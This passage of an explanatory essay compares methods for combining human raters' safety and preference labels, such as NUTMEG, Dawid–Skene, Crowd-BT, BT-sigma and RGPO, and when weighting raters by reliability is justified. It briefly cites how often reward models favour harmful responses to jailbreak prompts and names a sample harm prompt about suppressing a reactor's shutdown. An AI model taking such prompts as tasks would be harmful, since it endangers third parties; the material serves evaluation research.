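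Someone has to choose the rater groups before running NUTMEG, and the labels it produces depend on that choice. A project that groups its raters by gender may miss a disagreement between age groups. Combining traits can reveal more, as it did in DICES, but the groups soon become tiny. DICES has 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, so five labels on an item can't cover them all.

People within a group also differ. Most of the Black raters called the "lynching tree" conversation unsafe, and most of the White raters did not. NUTMEG would probably label it unsafe for the first group and safe for the second. It would then treat raters who disagreed with their own group's label as spammers on that item. The model was meant to keep genuine disagreement from being treated as error, but this can still happen within a group. Ivey and colleagues accept that real groups vary more than their model allows,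 and say that the simplification lets it focus on systematic differences.

Demographic groups may not be the right ones to use. Ivey and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and cite *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski and colleagues, 2023), which found that demographics explain little of the variation in some datasets. Raters' traits also explained little of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings.

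One reply is to group raters by how they label, as Mueller and Veinott did with the senators. NUTMEG could use such groups too, although Ivey and colleagues haven't tested this. Grouping by labels avoids guessing which traits matter and doesn't require personal data. But raters who always click "safe" agree with one another perfectly, so they could form their own group, for which the model would label every item safe and rate every member fully competent. Raters who judged the user's message instead of the chatbot's response could form another group. The method also needs much more overlap between raters than most harm datasets have; the senators had all voted on the same 19 questions.

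### Modelling each rater

A project can also model each rater individually rather than in groups. *Dealing with Disagreements*, by Davani and colleagues, proposes a single network that reads the text and has a separate output for each rater, trained on that rater's labels. The shared part of the network is trained on everyone's labels, so each output needs fewer examples than a separate classifier would. The network can then predict how each rater would label any item, including items that rater never saw. Averaging these predictions gives an estimate for the whole pool or any subset of raters.

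The network makes no assumption about which labels are correct, so it learns to imitate careless raters as well as careful ones. If a rater clicked "safe" throughout, that rater's output always predicts "safe", and a simple average gives it the same weight as any other. An output also learns little about a rater with only 17 labels. Ivey and colleagues used this method as their comparison for raw labels, and on politeness even majority voting often gave better results. However, they tested it on new raters, which plays down its main advantage, that it can learn a particular person's views, such as being strict about diets and relaxed about pranks. This is useful only if that person's opinion matters to the project.

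### Training on the full distribution

A simpler option is to train a classifier on the share of raters who chose each label. If three of five raters call a response harmful, the target is 0.6. With the usual training objective, the penalty for predicting a probability q is:

−0.6 ln(q) − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

This is smallest when q is 0.6, so the classifier learns to predict how divided people are. A share from five raters is a rough estimate, but the classifier can smooth out some of the noise by learning from many similar items.

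The target includes every label, even spam. If 40% of attentive raters find an item harmful but 15% of all raters always click "safe", the expected share of "harmful" labels falls to 34%. If the 15% click at random instead, an item that no attentive rater finds harmful still gets an expected share of 7.5%. Removing suspicious raters first is risky, because the filters that Fleisig and colleagues tested often removed dissenters rather than spammers.

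A reliability model's probabilities can also serve as training targets, but they measure confidence in a single true label, not the share of raters who chose it. Suppose 60 of 100 raters call an item harmful, and each is right 70% of the time. The share is 0.6, but if there is one true label and the raters err independently, the probability that the item is harmful is almost exactly 1. In simulations by Han and colleagues, training on such probabilities recovered the underlying relationship better than training on the most probable label. This result supports keeping a model's uncertainty about the true label, but these probabilities don't preserve disagreement over values, because they approach 0 or 1 as more people vote.

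### Asking raters to explain

All these methods try to infer the reason for a label from the label itself. In VariErr, which Weber-Genzel and colleagues introduced in 2024, raters instead explain the labels they chose and then judge whether the explanations are valid. A label counts as an error if the raters find its explanation invalid, but two different labels for the same item can both stay if their explanations are valid.

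An explanation from Rater D could settle many of the questions about their label on the fasting response. Somebody could check any medical claim it contained, and a remark about the user's age would suggest that the item is ambiguous. A rater who clicked without reading would struggle to write anything specific, though a language model could now write it for them.

The method takes much more work than collecting labels alone. If five raters each explain their label and judge the other four explanations, one item requires five labels, five explanations and 20 judgments. Ivey and colleagues also point out that NUTMEG works on existing datasets, whereas raters have to write new explanations for this method. VariErr's task was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and people can often settle disagreements about that by rereading the sentences. With harm labels, raters may reject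 an explanation because they don't share the values behind it. A majority vote on explanations would then exclude the same people's views as a majority vote on labels.

### Who chooses the final label

Each method leaves a different decision to the project:

| Method | Output for each item | What happens to spam | Decision that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus models with several groups | One answer per group found in the data | Can form a group of its own | Which groups are real, and which to follow |
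| NUTMEG | One label per group chosen in advance | The model discounts it within each group | Which groups to use, and which to follow |
| Per-rater model | One prediction per rater | The model imitates it | Whose predictions to combine, and how |
| Label distribution | The share of raters behind each label | Stays in the shares | Where to set the cut-off |
| VariErr | All labels with valid explanations | Raters can reject it as unexplained | Which valid label to use |

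Even if NUTMEG recovered every group's view perfectly, the developers would still have to choose a rule for turning those views into one decision, because a safety filter must either block a response or let it through. In the invented pool, following the larger group would label half of the contested items harmful, and following the smaller group would label the other half harmful. Blocking a response when either group objects would label all the contested items harmful, and blocking only when both groups object would label none of them harmful.

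Developers can avoid a single rule by treating users differently. Ivey and colleagues suggest training separate classifiers for separate populations, and some methods for preference labels similarly learn several reward functions. Developers then have to decide which classifier applies to which user, or let users choose. This works better for offensive jokes than for instructions that could hurt a third person, because that person doesn't get to choose the classifier.

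## How rater reliability is modelled in preference labels

Training a reward model combines raters' judgments even when only one rater labels each pair of responses, because it fits one set of scores to all the raters' choices.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response i has a score sᵢ, and the probability that a rater prefers response i to response j depends only on the difference between their scores:

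P(i preferred to j) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. If one scores 1 point higher, its probability is 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, 95%. In a reward model, a neural network computes the score from the prompt and the response, and training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this as the usual way to turn the comparisons of a whole population of raters into a single reward.

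If 60% of raters prefer the first of two responses, the best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, because the model then predicts 60%. The formula doesn't include who made each choice, so the fit depends only on the pooled share. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Who can we trust?* that, for panels of language models, fitting one set of scores to every judge's answers gives the same result as averaging the judges' answers first and then fitting the scores. The same algebra holds for people who all judge the same pairs. When each pair has only one rater, the network averages across similar pairs instead. If 60% of raters prefer thorough answers to short ones, thorough answers win about 60% of those comparisons, and the network learns to score them a little higher.

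Unlike a majority vote, pooling preserves the fact that raters were closely divided. This does little for the outvoted 40%, however, because the next stage trains the chatbot towards high-scoring responses, and the majority's choice scores higher whether the gap is 0.41 or 4.

### Pooled choices as a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study the effect of pooling labels when the reward model lacks information that affects raters' choices, such as which rater is choosing. They prove that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average probability of beating another response. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model flexible enough to assign any scores.

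At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each response as it actually won, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. A higher score means more predicted wins, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

Counting wins ignores how much each person cares about the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit each because they find the information a slight nuisance, while the other 20% gain 20 units each. (The unit values are invented.) Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1, or 3.2. But 80% of the choices go against it, so the reward model scores it 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

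With only two responses, a Borda count is just a majority vote. With three or more, the two can part ways. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X:

| Response | Share preferring it to X | To Y | To Z | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
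| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | −0.93 |

A majority of raters prefers X to each of the others, yet Y gets the highest score, and the model predicts that 58% of raters prefer Y to X when only 40% do. This outcome depends on Z being in the data. If the raters had compared only X and Y, X would have scored 0.41 higher than Y. Choosing Y may still be defensible, because no rater ranks it last.

Raters can also exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If everyone in the 60% group claimed to prefer Z to Y, Y's Borda count would fall to 0.40, Z's would rise to 0.50, and X would win with 0.60. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that pooled preference learning inherits this incentive to misreport from the voting rule.

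Pooling gives the same ranking as average benefit if the differences between raters behave like random noise with the same distribution for every response. This is plausible when the differences come from slips of attention, but much less so in the Pell Grant example. In general, no algorithm can recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because two populations can make identical choices but differ in how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't treat average benefit as obviously the better target, and they warn that it could be dangerous to cater to whoever holds the most extreme preferences.

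They also tested pooling on a public dataset in which raters picked the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The reward model's input didn't include which of the two criteria a rater had used. They measured how often reward models gave the higher score to a harmful response to a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. This happened for 52.4% of the prompts with a model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 3.7% with one trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 25.1% with one trained on both. A project could create the same mixture unintentionally by asking raters which response is "better" and leaving each to decide what that means.

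### Giving each rater a reliability

None of this distinguishes a careful rater from a careless one. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added a number for each rater to the Bradley–Terry model and called the result Crowd-BT. The number η is the probability that the rater's choice agrees with the true preference:

P(rater prefers i to j) = η σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + (1 − η) σ(sⱼ − sᵢ)

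A rater with η = 1 follows the ordinary model. At η = 0.5, the rater is equally likely to pick either response whatever their scores, so the rater's choices don't affect the scores. At η = 0, the rater reliably picks the wrong response, so each choice counts as a vote for the response the rater rejected.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a different formula, in which a competence β between −1 and 1 multiplies the score gap:

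P(rater prefers i to j) = σ(β(sᵢ − sⱼ))

This competence is not the same quantity as the one in MACE, which can't be negative. The two formulas for preferences also describe different kinds of imperfect rater:

| Score gap | Ideal rater | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Scaled gap, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% | 95% |

The Crowd-BT rater gets a fifth of all pairs wrong, however obvious the answer, like someone who sometimes clicks without looking. The rater with the scaled gap often gets close pairs wrong but gets nearly all the obvious ones right, more like someone with limited knowledge of the subject. The two are almost impossible to tell apart on pairs of moderate difficulty.

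Shejole and colleagues took their formula from earlier work and contributed a faster way to fit it, a version of EM that alternates between estimating raters' competence and responses' scores. It estimates a rater's competence from the gaps between the current scores of the responses they chose and the ones they rejected. If the scores in every pair differed by 1, a rater who chose the higher-scoring response in seven pairs out of ten would get a competence of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Five out of ten would give 0, and three out of ten would give about −0.85.

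They tested the method on two tasks with known answers. In one, 4,091 workers made about 250,000 judgments of which of two people in photographs was older. The method's fitted scores put 79.21% of pairs in the right order, against 79.01% for the plain Bradley–Terry model. In the other, workers compared the reading difficulty of short passages, and the method scored 69.59%, Bradley–Terry 68.04% and Crowd-BT 70.02%. The gains over Bradley–Terry are small. In the photograph task, this may be because the organisers had already removed workers who failed obvious test questions, leaving little spam to find.

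The advantage was much clearer when Shejole and colleagues added enough artificial spammers to the photograph data to make up 44% of the workers. Some clicked at random, some always chose the same side of the screen and some gave the opposite of the right answer. The plain model did much worse, while the models with a competence for each rater held up. None of the tests used preferences between chatbot responses. Questions about the age of people in photographs have correct answers, so a worker who disagrees with the rest can't simply have different tastes.

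### How a dissenter comes to look adversarial

Researchers working on these models usually call a rater with negative competence "adversarial" or "malicious". Chen and colleagues mention that such a rater may simply have misunderstood the question. A rater with stable tastes that most other raters don't share can also have negative competence.

Suppose that 70% of raters like thorough responses and 30% like short ones. In 60% of the pairs, the responses differ mainly in length. In the other 40%, one response is clearly better by both groups' standards. Each rater applies their own standard correctly 95% of the time. A rater who likes short responses agrees with the larger group on only 41% of pairs (0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05). If the larger group has a competence of 1, the best-fitting competence for the smaller group under the scaled model is about −0.3.

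The model now treats each of the smaller group's choices as evidence for the other response, so when a member picks the short response, the long one's score rises. The fitted gap in favour of long responses is 3.7, but would have been 2.9 without the smaller group. On the pairs where one response is plainly better, the group's correct choices count against that response, and the gap shrinks from 2.9 to 2.0. Including the smaller group's labels would therefore produce a reward model further from the group's views than leaving them out.

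If fewer pairs were about length, the competence would be low but positive. In the invented pool of harm raters, for example, the groups disagreed on only 20% of items, so such a model would give the smaller group's labels less weight but would not reverse them.

The choices alone don't show which side is the adversary, because the model has the same symmetry that allows labels to be swapped in Dawid–Skene. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) explain that reversing every score and every competence leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. They used the same scaled formula to train simulated robots, with simulated experts whose reliability they knew. With three reliable experts and one who reversed every preference, their method found the right orientation in all 200 runs. When three of the four experts reversed every preference, it found the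 wrong orientation in all 200 runs and treated the reliable expert as the adversary.

In tests of every mixture of ten reliable and reversed experts, the method's orientation switched from correct to reversed where the two groups were equal in number. This majority rule also depended on starting all the scores at zero. With large random starting scores, the method got the orientation right in only 36% of runs, even with three reliable experts out of four. In a preference dataset, the label "adversarial" may therefore mean only that a rater's taste differs from that of most other raters, or from the starting scores.

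### Judges that are language models

Qian and colleagues apply a similar idea to panels of language models. Their method, BT-sigma, divides the score gap by a number specific to each judge, so a judge with a large number has less influence on the scores. The judges give probabilities instead of plain choices, and the fit uses no human labels. With eight small open-weight models judging summaries, BT-sigma's rankings had an average correlation of 0.505 with human ratings, compared with 0.494 for the plain pooled model and 0.484 for Crowd-BT.

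BT-sigma mostly detects inconsistency. A judge is inconsistent if it prefers summary A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no set of scores fits all three preferences. The estimated reliabilities correlated at 0.90 with how rarely a judge produced such cycles, and at 0.72 with how well its rankings matched the human ones. But a judge that always picked the longer summary would never produce a cycle, and if most of the panel shared this bias, the method would rate all of them highly. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without known answers, nobody can tell a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

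### Dawid–Skene on preference labels

When several people have judged each pair, a project can go back to Dawid–Skene. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, do this with a method called RGPO. Each pair has one of three latent true labels: the first response is better, the second is better, or they tie. The method then works as follows:

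1. EM estimates a three-by-three confusion matrix for each rater and the probabilities of the three labels for each pair.
2. Each pair gets its most probable label, and pairs labelled as ties leave the training set.
3. A rater's reliability is the average of the three correct-answer probabilities in their matrix.
4. Each remaining pair gets a training weight, which is higher if the reliable raters agreed about it.

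In the last step, the method ignores tie votes and adds up the reliabilities of the raters on each side. Suppose that raters with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 chose the first response, one with 0.6 chose the second, and a fourth declared a tie. The first response has 1.5/2.1 of the total, or 71%. The entropy of a 71–29 split is 0.86 bits, so the agreement score, which is 1 minus the entropy, is 0.14. The formula ½(tanh(0.14) + 1) converts this score to a weight of 0.57. A unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.50, so even the most disputed pair has more than half the influence of a unanimous one.

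The reliability score penalises raters who never declare a tie. Such a rater scores only (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67, even if they always find the better response when there is one. Someone who answers without looking scores 0.33, whichever answers they favour, and so gets half the weight of that rater, whereas log-odds weights would give them none. The average on MultiPref was 0.65, which may partly reflect how willing people were to declare ties. The score also seems able to penalise raters who happened to label many ambiguous pairs, because Dawid–Skene has no parameter for an item's difficulty, although Huang and colleagues claim that it won't.

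### What RGPO gained on MultiPref

MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, 227 raters and four labels per pair. Huang and colleagues used it to train Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight chatbot, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula directly to the chatbot, without a separate reward model. They tested the chatbot on two automated benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 estimates how often its answers beat those of an older version of GPT-4, correcting for length, and Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on 500 difficult requests.

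| Training labels | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 35.55% | 43.70% |
| Equal votes, with agreement weights | 35.77% | 42.50% |
| Equal votes, low-confidence labels removed | 36.08% | 45.20% |
| Dawid–Skene labels, no weights | 37.48% | 45.40% |
| Full RGPO | 38.30% | 46.60% |

Most of the gain came from the Dawid–Skene labels. The weights added about a point on each benchmark, but only when they discounted disputed pairs mildly. When Huang and colleagues used the raw agreement scores as weights, so that an evenly split pair counted for nothing, the AlpacaEval figure dropped to 35.54%, level with equal votes. They attribute this to weaker training signals overall. Discounting disputed pairs heavily was therefore worse than not discounting them at all.

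The results also vary with a setting called λ, which controls how sharply the weights respond to agreement. Raising λ from 2.5 to 3 moved the AlpacaEval figure from 36.40% to 39.08%, a change nearly as large as the whole gain over equal votes. Every setting tested beat equal votes on both benchmarks, so the improvement is probably real for this chatbot, but its size is uncertain. With Qwen2.5-7B, another small chatbot, DPO gained about a point on AlpacaEval and lost about a point on Arena-Hard.

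The biggest change in the labels was the number of ties. Equal voting produced ties on 12.27% of the pairs, leaving 9,177 for training, while RGPO produced ties on 29.03%, leaving 7,424. Huang and colleagues report that RGPO made training about 19% faster and credit its handling of noise, but the 19% drop in the number of pairs explains the saving by itself.

Huang and colleagues regard the extra ties as ambiguous pairs that equal voting had forced into a decision. Some surely are, but the model can also label contested pairs as ties. Suppose that 30% of pairs are true ties, on which each rater picks each response 40% of the time and declares a tie 20% of the time. On the other pairs, raters choose the better response 70% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. If four raters split two against two, "tie" is the most probable label, at 36% against 32% for each response. The model assigns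 this label whether the four were nearly indifferent or two of them strongly wanted a short answer and two a long one. Since MultiPref's raters so often disagreed by more than a slight preference, many disputes could have been labelled as ties.

RGPO doesn't always treat an even split as a tie. Huang and colleagues give an example in which raters split two against two over a pair of answers about keeping food warm, and RGPO labelled the first answer the winner, though with a low weight. The raters who preferred it may have had higher reliabilities, or first responses may have won more often in the dataset.

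It remains unclear how much the reliabilities contributed beyond the removal of close calls. The comparison with low-confidence labels doesn't settle this, because it removed only 4% of individual labels. A better test would be to drop the 3,037 pairs with the narrowest ordinary votes and train on the rest.

### HelpSteer2 without the raters

The same doubt is stronger for the second dataset, HelpSteer2. Its labels don't record who gave them, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater. They treated all the first labels as one person's, all the second labels as another's, and so on up to six. The dataset had about 1,000 real raters, so each confusion matrix describes many people.

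RGPO still raised the AlpacaEval figure for Llama-3-8B with DPO from 28.78% to 31.82%. Huang and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the positions capture real differences in how people label, and they find larger score gaps between responses in the fourth and fifth positions than in the others. The way the labels were collected may explain this instead. The HelpSteer2 organisers added a fourth and fifth rater only when the first three disagreed, so if the list preserves that order, these positions contain mostly disputed items. If RGPO works about as well without knowing the raters' identities, its benefit may come less from finding reliable people than from setting aside disputed pairs. The benefit was also modest, since Llama-3-8B had scored 30.28% before this training.

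Huang and colleagues used only the helpfulness labels from both datasets, so the experiments provide no evidence about judgments of harm. An automated benchmark such as AlpacaEval also gives only one overall score for answer quality. If RGPO had dropped most of the pairs on which people who like short answers outvoted the others, the AlpacaEval score could have risen or fallen, and neither change would reveal the loss. Detecting it would require asking new raters with different tastes to compare the two chatbots and reporting each group's choices separately.

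### Matching the split

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) try to reproduce the division in a split vote rather than find a true preference behind it. They fit several weighted reward functions and aim for the weighted share of functions that prefer a response to match the share of raters who prefer it. They call this pairwise calibration and measure error as the average squared difference between the two shares.

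The example with X, Y and Z needs only two functions. One ranks the responses X, Y, Z and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them Y, Z, X and has a weight of 0.4. Together they reproduce all three splits exactly, whereas the single set of Bradley–Terry scores reversed the split between X and Y. Real data would need more functions, but Halpern and colleagues prove that the number required grows only in proportion to the inverse of the error allowed. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so they add functions one at a time, training each on what the earlier ones got wrong. In their experiments, the resulting sets were better calibrated than the best possible single function, which is easy to beat because it puts everyone on the same side of every pair.

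The method doesn't require rater identities, so it suits public preference data, but the functions it finds may not correspond to any real people. Suppose that 30% of raters choose the stricter answer about a diet and 30% choose the more relaxed answer about a prank. These could be the same people, as in the invented pool, or two entirely separate groups. The shares and the calibration are the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim only to find some set of functions that fits.

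Calibration also protects large minorities much better than small ones. Ignoring a group of 40% on a pair adds 0.16 to the squared error, while ignoring a group of 5% adds 0.0025. Halpern and colleagues prove that one can remove functions far from the mainstream with little loss of calibration, and present this as a safeguard against extreme views. The same procedure would remove harmless but rare views equally well. Like training on vote shares, the method also retains spam, and it assumes that each rater has a preference to record, which *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions.

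Siththaranjan and colleagues propose something in between, a single model that gives each response a range of scores instead of one number. A wide range suggests that raters judged the response by different standards. On the mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, they ranked responses by the bottom 1% of the range, so a response ranked well only if it was acceptable by nearly every standard. In one version, this cut the share of jailbreak prompts on which the model favoured the harmful response from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The rule is cautious, like flagging an item whenever any rater objects, and for a question about necklaces it would favour an answer that no rater disliked.

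Halpern and colleagues suggest that, after training a chatbot for each reward function, developers could show users all the answers, let them pick the chatbot that suits them, or choose one at random according to the weights. With random selection, the answer preferred by a group of 40% would be given 40% of the time, but often to users who wanted the other one.

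## When weighting raters by reliability is justified

A project can weight raters by how often they are right only if their labels can be correct or incorrect. Whether they can depends on what the organisers asked the raters to do, as with Rater D's label on the fasting response.

### Applying a policy or giving an opinion

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one belief that the organisers wrote into the guidelines. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views. A social media company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what different people find hateful needs descriptive ones.

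When prescriptive labels conflict, either somebody misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate. Röttger and colleagues list MACE among the tools for finding the raters' errors. For descriptive labels, they object to any single label, including the majority's, because it hides the differences the organisers set out to record. They think most language datasets fall somewhere in between, so the labels neither follow one standard consistently nor record a range of views that can be interpreted.

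They also ran an experiment in which 60 people, randomly split into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

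The short definition didn't raise agreement. The people who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their personal views, which suggests that they were giving personal views too. A project that supplies a sentence or two of policy and then treats dissent as error may therefore be penalising raters for their opinions. IBM's guideline that a response is unsafe if it is "unsafe by common-sense" probably has a similar effect.

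Detailed guidelines made raters consistent, but consistent labels can still be wrong. Twenty people can agree because they all follow a bad rule or share a bias. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels without eliminating it.

### When the policy itself needs judgment

Even long guidelines contain words that raters must interpret, like "demeaning" and "dangerous". Suppose a policy forbids responses that demean people for their religion, and a chatbot tells a mild joke about a priest. One rater skims the joke and misses that the character is a priest. Another notices this but thinks the joke is too gentle to demean anyone. Both mark it as allowed, but only the rater who skimmed has clearly made a mistake.

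Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call the latitude that raters have in such cases "alignment discretion". In their example, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Three raters who accept the same principles may prefer different responses if one prioritizes accuracy, another referral to a doctor and the third calming the user. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes the same point about the principle "avoid harm", which leaves raters to decide how to trade harm off against free speech in a borderline case.

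Better guidelines can remove some of this disagreement. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot samples to find and fix gaps in its rules before five people labelled each sample. All five gave different labels on only about 1% of samples, and the paper concludes that the remaining disagreement is concentrated in boundary cases. The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because with five possible labels, five people answering at random would all differ only about 4% of the time.

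Some gaps can't be closed without taking a side. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule that responses should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who clarifies it has to decide whose idea of equality counts. Hiring experts may not help either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts judging the safety of mental health chatbots disagreed because they worked from different frameworks and norms.

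Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, but judges' decisions gradually build up into precedents that others can review and correct, while raters usually record no reasons for their choices. A project could borrow the idea of precedent by having its designers rule on the priest joke, add the ruling to the guidelines, and count as errors only later labels that contradict it. The lenient rater's earlier label would not count as an error, because the policy had no settled answer before the ruling.

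When the policy clearly settles only some items, reliability estimates should come from those items. A model fitted to the whole table of labels can't identify them by itself. It also helps to split a question so that weighting is applied only to the parts it suits. For example, weighting is suitable for "Is this joke about a religious group?" even if it isn't suitable for "Is it demeaning?"

### Extension, evidence and authority

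Coyne describes three roles that a rater's label can play, and each supports a different kind of aggregation.

In the first role, raters extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing raters. Weighting by reliability fits this role well if reliability means agreement with the designers. Dawid–Skene measures agreement with the raters' consensus, which is a poor substitute if most raters have misunderstood the designers in the same way. The designers can also overrule any label, even a unanimous one.

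Labels can also be evidence about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. Condorcet's theorem and the log-odds weights describe this situation, so giving knowledgeable raters extra weight is easy to justify. Knowledge about harm, though, may come from experience. Coyne points out that often only people in the relevant position can foresee how something will hurt them. A model that weights raters by agreement may discount those people, as it would the cautious rater who notices a coded insult.

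When labels are used as evidence of how a community's opinion divides, the natural result is a share, such as "38% find this offensive". The appropriate weights make the panel resemble the community and don't depend on raters' reliability. Suppose that 80 of 100 raters are young and 20 are old, but the community is evenly split between young and old. If 30% of the young raters and 70% of the old raters find an item offensive, the raw share is 38% and the adjusted share is 50%.

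Whether weighting raters by reliability is justified depends partly on how the question is worded. If 60% of people find a joke offensive, a rater who answers "no" to "Do you find this offensive?" may be reporting their own view accurately, but "no" is the wrong answer to "Would most people find this offensive?" Some people judge public opinion better than others, so a reliability model could be useful for the second question even though it is unsuitable for the first.

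Finally, raters may have authority to settle a question because of the people they represent. Coyne doubts that a lone rater has this authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developers have agreed to let them decide. Majority rule is then the default, especially if the same people vote on many questions and those who lose one vote can win another. The smaller group in the invented pool has a weaker reason to accept the result, because it loses most of the contested votes.

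The table gives examples for each role. The first three columns follow Coyne, and the last draws out what his argument implies for reliability weights:

| Role of the label | Example | Suitable result | Weight by reliability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends the designers' judgment | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | One label | Yes, measured against the designers' labels |
| Evidence of a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | Usually one label | Yes |
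| Evidence of a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat a song's offensive words? | A share | Not if raters give their own views |
| Authority | Should the chatbot take a side in a political controversy? | The outcome of a fair procedure | No |

Many projects mix these roles without meaning to. OpenAI told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", leaving them to guess whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain the low agreement in this field. He recommends a separate labelling process for each quality, with the raters' role chosen to suit it. That would be more expensive, and some qualities will still be hard to assign to one role. "Dangerous", for example, combines a fact about how likely an injury is with a view about how much risk is acceptable.

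### Preferences that may not exist

All of these roles assume that the rater has a judgment to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often false. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and they call such answers non-attitudes. People also construct preferences on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a small change in wording can change the answer.

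Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. One person rated the same exchange, in which the user writes "Hello" and the chatbot offers to help, as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Since they had selected the cases for inconsistency, these numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

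Harm ratings were unstable too. In PluriHarms, when the same person rated prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The second request sounds more like ordinary engineering, so the rater may have had a view but misread the prompt.

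If raters have no preference between two responses, aggregation can't recover one. Suppose every rater is indifferent but picks whichever response comes first 60% of the time. A majority of 101 raters will choose the first response 98% of the time, and swapping the order will change which response wins. Reliability weights won't correct this. Dawid–Skene may even give the most weight to the raters who choose the first response most consistently, because it can't distinguish a shared habit from a shared perception of quality.

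Constructed preferences are less of a problem. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it, and that training on such choices can be reasonable. They reject the view that richer statistical models of noise are enough, because the inconsistency they found was not symmetrical. In PluriHarms, less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and filtering them out reversed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts.

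The effect is large, but it doesn't show that the filtered labels are better. Some of the association could come from the scale, since a person who rates most prompts near 100 has less room to vary than one who rates them near 50. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting by consistency would improve a reward model.

### The argument for unequal votes

The case for weighting is strongest when some raters don't read the items. Suppose that three of five raters are careful and each independently catches 90% of harmful responses, while the other two always click "safe". A majority vote among the three careful raters would catch 97% of harmful responses, because two of them can outvote a mistake by the third. Giving the other two raters equal votes lowers this to 73%, because a response is then labelled harmful only if all three careful raters catch it.

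Fairness doesn't seem to require counting the two inattentive raters' clicks. They haven't expressed a view about the responses, so ignoring their clicks doesn't silence them. If the labels train a filter meant to catch instructions for making a weapon, the people it protects have a strong complaint against a method that lets inattentive clicks determine the labels.

### May's theorem

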